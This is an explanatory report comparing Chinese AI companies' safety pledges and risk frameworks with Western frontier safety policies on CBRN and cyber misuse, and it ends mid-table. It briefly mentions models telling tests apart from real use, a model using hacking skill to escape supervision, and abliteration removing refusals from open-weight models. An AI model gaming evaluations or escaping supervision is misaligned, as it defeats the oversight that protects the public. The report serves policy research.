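# Chinese AI companies' safety commitments and risk frameworks on weapons and cyber misuse

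## Who the actors are and what is being compared

Since 2024, several Chinese AI companies have signed voluntary safety pledges, and Chinese research bodies have written risk frameworks that use much the same vocabulary as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Chinese state issues its own guidance on AI risk through a national standards committee. The question is whether the companies follow Western developers or Chinese state guidance in how they treat chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse.

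The question has become more pressing because the best Chinese models are now good at hacking, and many of them are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run or modify them. In July 2026 Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones in cyber capability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled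 tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, gives a longer lag of six to seven months for open-weight models.

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable, because the closed models made some of their biggest jumps in the spring of 2026. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. "Close to the frontier" therefore describes the gap in time more accurately than the gap in skill. The results cover only cyber, and UK AISI warns against inferring anything from them about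 other abilities, including help with biological or chemical weapons.

### Misuse, uplift and thresholds

Catastrophic misuse means deliberately using an AI model to cause mass harm, here with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or large cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Catastrophic misuse is one part of malicious use. It excludes scams, propaganda and models that escape their operators' control, although Chinese and Western documents often discuss loss of control alongside weapons.

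Uplift is the usual term for the help a model gives beyond what the user could have managed without it. Finding the mistake in a novice's failed procedure for making a nerve agent is uplift because it makes an attack easier, while reciting an encyclopaedia entry on nerve agents gives the user nothing new. Uplift is easier to see in cyber, because attack code either works or it doesn't.

Microsoft draws this line more explicitly than most. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces Microsoft's wording in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies. Microsoft rates a model "low" on CBRN if it doesn't answer such queries or answers only with public information. The rating is "medium" if the model gives some help to a person with a relevant PhD working on a known threat. It is "high" if the model gives meaningful uplift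 to someone with an ordinary science education working on a known threat, or to an expert working on a novel one. It is "critical" if the model significantly lowers the barriers to a known threat for a low-skilled person, or helps an expert towards a highly dangerous new one.

The assessment then depends on the baseline. OpenAI's baseline is what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Because many models are free to download, it matters whether a developer can excuse its own model by pointing out that a rival's already gives the same help. Neither OpenAI's baseline nor Google DeepMind's allows that excuse. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which seems to leave more room for it.

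It is hard to measure uplift, or how much access to a model helps novices. Anthropic ran uplift trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and added automated tests of how well the model handled the work of acquiring a pathogen, but results like these are rarely conclusive. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

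A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, patch safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses all of these options, as UK AISI explains, and anyone who has the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. An open-weight developer therefore has to apply any threshold before release, because it can do little afterwards if the model crosses one.

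### The Chinese bodies and companies

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a group of companies and academic institutions, issued the Chinese industry's own safety pledge. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, manages the alliance, so it is less independent of the state than its name suggests. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of government-linked Chinese institutions doing work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes, says CAICT probably has a high degree of influence over the industry through this role. CAICT also tests models, and companies have a commercial reason to take part because they can show good scores to customers.

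TC260 is the National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee, part of China's official standards body. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees its work. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary, but it comes closest to a general statement of how the Chinese state wants developers to think about AI risk.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institute whose main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry. Safety is not its stated focus, though it has built widely used tests, and its director, Zhou Bowen, speaks publicly about severe risks. The laboratory wrote its risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Concordia also runs a monitoring platform that, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control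 risks in models from 15 developers worldwide. In November 2026, Concordia published another framework with Z.ai. This collaboration is a reason to check Concordia's judgements of Z.ai against someone else's.

These groups overlap. CAICT and Concordia jointly collected examples of good safety practice in 2024. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. Some of its members do, but Singer and colleagues could not always determine how good that testing was.

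Researchers at Tsinghua University started Z.ai, which is based in Beijing and signed its 2024 pledges under its old name, Zhipu AI. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and MiniMax are younger start-ups.

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by the American evaluator METR, includes Zhipu and MiniMax among the companies that had agreed to publish a safety framework but had not yet done so. The comparison is therefore uneven. A Western framework is a company's statement about its own conduct, while the closest Chinese documents come mostly from a laboratory, an industry alliance and a standards committee. None of these bodies decides when DeepSeek or Moonshot releases a model.

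### What Western frameworks contain

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best-known ones. METR found nine common elements across the twelve policies in force in December 2025. These include capability thresholds, the timing of tests, deployment safeguards, protection of model weights against theft, conditions for halting, oversight and periodic revision.

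The developer first describes a way its model could contribute to mass harm, such as by helping a novice build a known biological weapon. It then sets a threshold at the ability the model would need to do that, and tests the model, trying to draw out its full ability. If the model is near or over the threshold, the developer adds the safeguards its policy prescribes. If those safeguards are inadequate, it holds the model back.

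Practice is less uniform than this outline. Only six of the twelve companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. "Western" is a loose label, since G42 is from the United Arab Emirates and Naver, another of the twelve, is South Korean. Coverage of weapons varies too. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA cover all four CBRN hazards. OpenAI and Meta cover only biological and chemical weapons, and Magic and G42 only biological ones. Leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons therefore does not by itself put a Chinese document out of line with Western practice.

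The Western documents are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that sets out how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice commit to defining measurable risk tiers. Companies may therefore have made some of these commitments to comply with the law rather than out of conviction. All twelve companies also provide for revising their policies, so individual thresholds may have changed since METR's count.

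### Six points of comparison

This reference condenses METR's elements into six criteria for assessing any company or institution, Chinese or Western. No regulator or developer uses these six as a set.

| Does the organisation... | Closest element in METR's comparison | Policies that have it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| name the hazard? | Threat models | 11 (biological weapons), 10 (offensive cyber operations) |
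| set a threshold? | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| test before release? | Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| tie safeguards to the threshold? | Deployment mitigations | 12 |
| undertake to stop? | Conditions for halting deployment, and for halting development | 9 and 8 |
| publish results? | Accountability | 12 |

Two of these figures make the Western companies look better than they should. All twelve describe safeguards, but Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds, so at most nine can tie safeguards to thresholds. METR also defines accountability as oversight inside and outside the company, which need not involve publishing anything. Publication of results is on the list because it is the part of accountability that an outsider can check.

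The six points do not include protecting model weights from theft, although eleven of the twelve policies do. Such protection matters before release, but it means little if the company then gives the weights away. The six points are also not equally important, since a company gives up nothing by naming a hazard but could lose its next product by committing to stop.

### Timeline

Two of the Chinese frameworks have a version 2.0, so the short names in this list matter.

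- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit (the Seoul Commitments).
- September 2024: TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (the TC260 framework).
- December 2024: the AIIA's AI Safety Commitments (the AIIA Commitments).
- July 2025: the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (the Shanghai framework), and the laboratory's companion test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).
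- September 2025: TC260 framework 2.0.
- February 2026: version 1.5 of the laboratory's test report, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026).
- July 2026: Shanghai framework 2.0.
- September 2026: TC260 framework 3.0, the subject of a 23 September issue of the newsletter Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.
- November 2026: the Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework, by Concordia AI and Z.ai (the open-weight companion).

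### What each kind of evidence can show

Pledges and frameworks show what an organisation was willing to endorse. They are evidence of its intent and of which ideas have become respectable in China, but a company can sign a pledge without changing its practices.

Tests show what a model can do and what it refuses to do, but they reveal much less about why. If a Chinese model refuses a question about pathogens, its developer may have been following a safety pledge or Chinese content rules, and the refusal looks the same either way. Test results can also make a model look safer than it is, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The tester's position also matters. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published some of the most detailed work on GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, for Anthropic, a competitor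 of Z.ai. Shanghai AI Laboratory exists to help the industry whose models it tests.

Company disclosures show which precautions a developer chose to describe. A company that publishes nothing about its testing may have tested in private or not tested at all. A low score in a rating that relies on disclosure may therefore reflect secrecy as much as neglect.

Decisions about releasing models are the best evidence of conduct, because a company gives something up when it holds a model back. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company that treated cyber misuse as only a matter of wording would have had no reason to wait. But Z.ai fixed the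 length of the delay in advance and released the weights that same month, so the delay doesn't show what the company would have done if the tests had gone badly.

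## What the Seoul and Chinese industry pledges say

### The Seoul Commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The summit was the second in a series of government meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. Sixteen companies signed the commitments, which are voluntary, and no outside body can enforce them.

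Each signer of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed to publishing a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. This is the main deliverable, and it appears in the opening paragraph. Eight numbered clauses then describe how signers should manage severe risks.

Clause I commits signers to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, it should also consider results from outside evaluators, including the signer's own government.

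Clause II covers thresholds, and most of the other clauses depend on it. The signer sets the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, then monitors whether a model has passed or is nearing it. The signer must explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk. A threshold can refer to a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached it. A statement such as "We will not release an unacceptably dangerous model" would not meet that requirement. Microsoft's "high" rating for CBRN comes much closer because it specifies both the user and the threat.

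Clauses III and IV commit the signer to explaining which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, and to continuing to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below them. If no safeguards can achieve that, the signer promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the document, but the company both sets the thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them, so a company that never wanted to stop could set them very high.

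The other four clauses are less demanding. Signers pledge to keep improving their methods (V), assign people and resources to the work (VI), tell the public how they are implementing the commitments (VII) and explain what role outsiders play (VIII). Clause VII has a large exception for information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. A company may withhold such information from the public but should still share it with trusted parties such as its home government.

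Clause II of the Seoul Commitments advises companies to seek input on thresholds, as appropriate, from the government of the country where they are headquartered. For a Chinese company, that is the Chinese government. A Chinese company could therefore honour the commitments with thresholds that Chinese officials helped to write, so signing them does not mean choosing Western practice over Chinese state guidance.

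The definition of frontier AI leaves another gap. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, it excludes a model several months behind the leaders, as the best Chinese open-weight models were on cyber in mid-2026. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) are an earlier set of company pledges. Where those pledges mention particular models, they apply to any generative model more powerful overall than the company's own current best, which would include each new flagship from a company that trails its competitors. The British and South Korean governments presumably read their own definition loosely, since they accepted signers such as Samsung and Naver that were not among the leaders in 2024.

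### How three Chinese companies came to sign

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signers of the Seoul pledge. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The other six were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

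The drafters had wanted more Chinese companies to sign. They approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) by Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Singer adds that the others did not necessarily stay out for lack of interest, but he does not explain why Zhipu agreed when they did not. At the time, Zhipu was a start-up with the third-largest share of China's market for language models sold to businesses.

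The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) highlights near the top that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had promised to hold back models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. In the same release, Peng Zhang, chief executive of Zhipu, a Chinese signatory, wrote about artificial general intelligence and the need to align AI with human values, but did not mention misuse or thresholds. Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese research centre on long-term AI, called risk thresholds one of the core elements of frontier safety and wanted them to be interoperable between institutes, companies and countries.

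The British government added two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, to its list of signers on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). 01.AI is an open-source developer founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. The update brought the total to twenty signers, three of them Chinese.

MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the French summit opened, which was the deadline for publishing a framework. That left them almost no time to produce the main deliverable. METR's list of companies that had yet to publish a framework includes both Zhipu and MiniMax.

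### The AIIA Commitments

By then all three companies had also signed a Chinese pledge. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance launched its AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024, seven months after Seoul, with seventeen signers. Eleven of them were known for building large language models:

- the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and ByteDance through its cloud business Volcano Engine
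- the older AI companies iFlytek and SenseTime
- the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI

The other six were Ant Group (payments), 360 (computer security), Megvii (image recognition), Fourth Paradigm (business software), China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Moonshot is on neither this list nor the Seoul one.

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) consists of a preamble and six commitments. The preamble describes the pledge as industry self-regulation, open to oversight by "all stakeholders", but it gives them no way to exercise that oversight.

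Under Commitment I, a company appoints someone to lead on AI safety, sets up a specialist team and manages risk throughout development and deployment. It also sets "realistic safety risk baselines", the closest thing in the document to a threshold. The alliance does not specify whether a baseline is a minimum standard that every product has to meet or a level of danger that no model may reach. It also does not require a company to publish its baselines or to take any particular action when a model fails to meet them.

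In Commitment I of the Chinese pledge, companies also promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The Seoul Commitments have no equivalent. They mention model weights only as something to protect from theft, and only if the weights are unreleased, a limit that suited open-weight developers such as Meta and Mistral. The Chinese pledge at least implies that releasing a model openly requires its own precautions, but it doesn't describe them or suggest that a company might ever have to withhold the weights.

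Under Commitment II, companies have specialist red teams attack a model to find its weaknesses before they release or update it. For large models, they give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. An unreliable model could hurt ordinary customers in these areas. A company could complete all of these tests without checking whether its model helps someone culture a pathogen or break into a power grid.

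Commitments III and IV cover the security of data and infrastructure in more detail than the Seoul text does. Companies pledge to watch for data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. They also pledge to encrypt operational data, control access to it, and prevent their models from leaking business secrets or users' files. For their own systems, they pledge to run regular penetration tests, which are simulated break-ins, and to maintain an emergency plan for security incidents.

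In Commitment V, on transparency, companies pledge to disclose how they govern safety and to describe a model's capabilities, uses and limits. They can tell the public about risks through model documentation or service agreements. In Commitment VI, they pledge to research the risks of newer applications, particularly AI agents and robots. The examples given are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements".

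### The two texts compared

| Does the pledge... | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| name the hazard? | No. They refer to "severe risks" and to misuse in general | No. They mention bias, discrimination and uncontrollable systems |
| set a threshold? | They require each company to set its own, in a form that allows a check for breaches | They ask each company for "risk baselines", with no further requirements |
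| require tests before release? | Yes, and during training where appropriate | Yes, and before updates |
| tie safeguards to the threshold? | Yes | No. They require safeguards but do not link them to the baselines |
| include an undertaking to stop? | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risks below the threshold | No |
| require published results? | In part. Companies publish a framework and report on implementation, with exceptions | In part. Companies disclose governance measures, capabilities, limits and research findings |

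The pledges agree most closely on testing before release. Neither clearly requires a company to publish the results of its dangerous-capability tests, so an outsider could not use either pledge to demand them. The pledges differ most in the middle rows of the table. The Seoul text links a threshold to safeguards and then to a halt. The Chinese text has baselines that might serve as thresholds, but it does not link them to safeguards or a halt.

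### Neither pledge names a weapon

Neither document mentions biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks carried out with the help of a model. Both treat cybersecurity as protection for the company. The Seoul signers pledge to protect their unreleased weights, and the Chinese signers pledge to protect their data and servers. The English text of the 2024 Chinese pledge does not mention misuse.

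The drafters of both pledges had more specific language available. The White House pledges of 2023 committed companies to red-teaming for national security concerns "such as bio, cyber". At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed a separate statement on severe risks, which gave help with acquiring chemical or biological weapons as an example, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. China did not join that statement. In December 2024, however, the month of the AIIA Commitments, researchers at a Chinese think tank close to the national security authorities recommended preventing the misuse of AI in CBRN, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

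Signing either pledge is therefore no evidence of a company's views on weapons. DeepSeek, for example, committed to red-team its models when it signed in December 2024, but it could have kept that promise by testing only their medical and legal advice. Any evidence that Chinese and Western companies have converged on CBRN or cyber misuse has to come from other sources.

The omission matters less in the Seoul text, because clause II obliges each company to give specific examples of intolerable risk in its own framework. Nearly all the company policies that METR compared name biological weapons and offensive cyber operations. Clause II also advises companies to align their thresholds with international agreements that their home governments have joined. China belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a Chinese signer that followed this advice would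 find it hard to omit those weapons. But clause II has these effects only if the company writes a framework, and the AIIA Commitments do not require a second document that names the hazards.

In July 2025, CAICT, the government think tank that manages the alliance, launched a revised pledge at a conference in Shanghai with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. They issued it in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) comes slightly closer to addressing weapons and cyber misuse than the earlier pledge. Its main changes are a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a new promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse "in high-risk scenarios".

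Despite its title, the revised pledge is not a frontier safety framework. "High-risk scenarios" could well include weapons, but the drafters did not say so, and they added no thresholds and no commitment to stop. They also kept the risk baselines, which in the Chinese text should fit a company's "actual needs", an even looser standard than the English "realistic". The published text does not list signers, so it does not show whether other companies have joined the original seventeen, which the alliance had called the "first" to sign.

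### Singer's case that the Chinese text came from Seoul

Singer argued in January 2025 that the AIIA Commitments were directly inspired by the Seoul commitments. He points to similar promises on red-teaming, transparency, safety research and the use of AI for global problems, and to passages with the same wording. He also sees a pattern of China launching a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international one. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Singer thinks a policy idea lasts longer in China if officials can trace it to Chinese roots.

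The two pledges are similar. The Seoul signers promise to report a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate domains of use, and the Chinese signers promise information on capabilities, "applicable fields" and limitations. Both pledges end a list of promises with one to help solve the world's or society's biggest problems. The Chinese drafters had very likely read the Seoul text.

However, nearly all of these parallels are with one paragraph of the Seoul document, a list of "current best practices" that comes before the eight clauses. That paragraph was not new in Seoul. The British government acknowledged that the commitments built on earlier ones, including the American pledges of 2023, whose first item was "internal and external red-teaming". The shared wording shows that the Chinese drafters knew the international template for company pledges. It is weaker evidence that they borrowed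 from Seoul in particular, because they left out its distinctive parts, the thresholds and the promise to stop.

The Seoul signers promise red-teaming to identify severe threats. The Chinese signers promise to red-team their models before release, without mentioning severe threats. Singer also overstates the similarity between the texts when he describes both as promising red-teaming for that purpose. The Chinese pledge applies to AI models generally, while Seoul covers only frontier models.

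The idea of an industry pledge also had a Chinese precedent. In May 2019, five years before Seoul, the same alliance published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in the AI industry, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), so the drafters of the 2024 pledge did not need a foreign example. Singer also mentions the 2019 pledge, but he uses it to argue that the alliance's pledges tend to foreshadow regulation.

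He hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments around the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI signed ten days after he published, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other large companies did not.

### Why the Chinese pledge has no red lines

According to Singer, the main difference is that the Seoul Commitments focus on red lines, his term for thresholds that companies should not cross, and on what companies will do if they reach them. The Chinese pledge has more on data and infrastructure, and it includes a line on open source. Concordia AI's newsletter also found that the Seoul Commitments put more emphasis on critical risk thresholds.

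He cautiously offers an economic explanation. The Chinese government wants AI to boost growth. After its crackdown on technology companies during the Covid years, it also wanted to show that it would not overregulate them again, and red lines might have looked too restrictive.

Some official language from the period supports him. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published three months before the AIIA Commitments, lists the innovative development of AI as a priority. But the same list of principles puts "equal emphasis on development and security". In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence if the brakes are not under control. A government can value both development and security, so general statements like these are weak evidence for either view.

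CAICT, a think tank inside a government ministry, asked the seventeen companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were implementing the pledge, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. According to Concordia AI, the request cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which are both built around capability thresholds. CAICT probably would not have cited them as references if thresholds had been politically unwelcome.

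Chinese companies were not consistently averse to red lines either. MiniMax and 01.AI accepted the Seoul thresholds about six weeks after signing a Chinese pledge that contained no thresholds. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, among its initial supporters on its *Individual Signatories* page. He signed as an individual, so his signature does not commit his company, but it is evidence against the idea that red lines were a taboo subject for Chinese developers.

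A simpler explanation is that the Western companies already had thresholds and the Chinese companies did not. When the Seoul Commitments came out, OpenAI's Anna Makanju described them as promoting practices like the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted the year before. OpenAI was therefore already doing most of what Clause II called for. The Chinese alliance had no published company policy of that kind to build on. It also needed wording that suited a payments company and two telecom operators, although this can't be the whole reason, since the Seoul signers included IBM and Samsung.

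This explains the 2024 text better than it explains the July 2025 revision. By then CAICT had known about the American frameworks for months, but it still left out thresholds. That same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had helped launch the revised pledge, and Concordia AI published a framework that contains red lines. Chinese institutions were apparently willing to propose red lines in a research document but not to ask companies to sign up to them. A narrower version of Singer's argument fits that pattern well, in which the institutions accepted the idea of red lines but were reluctant to impose them on an industry that the government wanted to grow.

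### The Paris Call of November 2026

A later declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), does name the hazards, but no Chinese company was among its published signers. It came out of a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted on 9 November 2026. The signers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and cite the Seoul Commitments as part of the groundwork.

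The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine governments, but lists only nine companies, without Sakana AI. Neither list includes MiniMax, 01.AI or Zhipu's successor Z.ai, the three Chinese signers of the Seoul pledge. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, so Chinese companies could still join.

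Their absence from the Paris Call is weak evidence that they neglect CBRN misuse. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the Chinese and American governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Google has one of the best-known safety frameworks in the industry, so a company can decline the Paris Call and still take CBRN misuse seriously. It is also unclear whether the organisers invited any Chinese developer.

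The wording on open-weight models would not have been much of an obstacle to signing. Developers acknowledge the benefits of open weights and the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, including through "abliteration", a technique that strips out its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they accept no limit on releasing such models. Their promise to build shutdown mechanisms covers only operations within their control, which excludes copies that others have downloaded. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which both release open-weight models, signed on those terms.

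## The risk framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework centred on thresholds, which CAICT again left out when it revised its industry pledge that month. The two organisations released version 2.0 a year later. The framework covers cyber, biological and chemical misuse, sets warning levels as well as limits, and calls for suspending a model that crosses a limit. Companies don't have to adopt it, but one that did would have much of what the Seoul Commitments require in a safety framework.

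### Where the red and yellow lines came from

The lines predate the framework and appear in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The title refers to a graph of safety against capability, where progress follows a 45-degree line if both improve at the same pace.

In that paper, the red line marks extreme risk, and the yellow line is an early warning that a system's abilities are approaching the red line. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need more rigorous assurance and stronger safety protocols.

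The paper presents the yellow line as a way to complement and extend existing policies, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. This explicit reference is better evidence of Western influence than Singer had for the AIIA Commitments, where he had to infer Seoul's influence from similar promises and shared phrases.

### The six stages

Shanghai AI Lab lists six stages in the framework: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Version 2.0 keeps all six, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the companion document by Concordia AI and Z.ai.

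**Identification.** The developer first works out how its model could cause serious harm. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* page sorts the possibilities into four domains by the source of the threat:

- misuse, where the threat is a malicious outsider
- loss of control, where it is the model's own tendency to undermine human control
- accidents, where it is human error or a model's misjudgement, especially in safety-critical infrastructure
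- systemic risks, where it is a mismatch between the technology and social or economic institutions

One ability can fall into more than one risk domain. A model's skill at breaking into networks is a misuse risk if a criminal directs the model, and a loss-of-control risk if the model uses that skill to escape supervision. The two risks need different safeguards, since closing the criminal's account doesn't stop a model that acts on its own.

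The developer then needs thresholds for each serious risk, called red lines and yellow lines. A red line is an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to that outcome.

The next stage is analysis, in which the developer finds out whether its model has crossed a yellow line. Tse and colleagues recommend doing this before development, before deployment, and continuously afterwards. The first two rounds help the developer decide whether to deploy the model, and the third informs work on the next generation of models.

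**Evaluation.** The developer uses the results to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. If the risk is too high, the developer keeps adding safeguards and re-evaluating the model until the risk is acceptable.

A model's zone determines which safeguards it needs. For a model in the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on verifying customers' identities, restricting its inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how people use it.

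On governance, Version 2.0 focuses on the developer's internal arrangements, such as risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility. METR found similar oversight in all twelve of the company policies it compared.

The stages follow ordinary risk management, so they are not very distinctive. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar sequence five months before version 1.0 of the Shanghai framework, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The resemblance is poor evidence that one group copied the other, because it could easily come from a shared source.

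### Deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability

The framework's main tool for analyzing any threat, called E-T-C, covers where people will use the model (deployment environment), who or what could trigger the harm (threat source), and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible (enabling capability).

The deployment environment is the setting in which the model operates, including the users, the industry, the regulations, the infrastructure it depends on and the available oversight. The same model can be low-risk in one setting and high-risk in another. For example, a bank's security team might use a hacking model on the bank's own systems and log every action, while an anonymous user could use it on someone else's network.

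The threat source can be a malicious user, a flaw in the model's goals, a human mistake or an unforeseen interaction between the model and its surroundings. In deliberate misuse, the source is a person or group, so the analyst has to decide how skilled and well funded the attacker is.

Enabling capability means what the model can do "without additional safeguards", including things the developer never intended. A refusal is a safeguard, so a model that could explain how to do something dangerous but refuses to still has the enabling capability. This fits the Western practice of trying to draw out a model's full ability before judging its risk.

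The framework focuses particularly on bottleneck capabilities, which most directly determine whether an attack can succeed. If an attacker can find written instructions but cannot work out why a procedure keeps failing, the bottleneck is the ability to diagnose failures. A model's score on a quiz about dangerous substances is then weak evidence of how much it would help the attacker.

E-T-C is a sensible way to think about misuse, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Its three dimensions have no common scale and no formula for combining them. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension, society's resilience to harm, and recommend a "holistic judgment" across all four instead of a separate test for each. Two careful analysts could therefore put the same model in different zones. A developer could also make its model look safer by assuming a well-supervised environment or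 an unskilled attacker. Under the Seoul Commitments, it must be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold, and a holistic judgement makes that harder for outsiders.

### What each zone requires

Shanghai AI Laboratory set out the consequences of each zone in its July 2025 report on applying version 1.0.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable | Deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it |
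| Yellow | The model has crossed an early-warning line | Strengthen the safeguards and control deployment |
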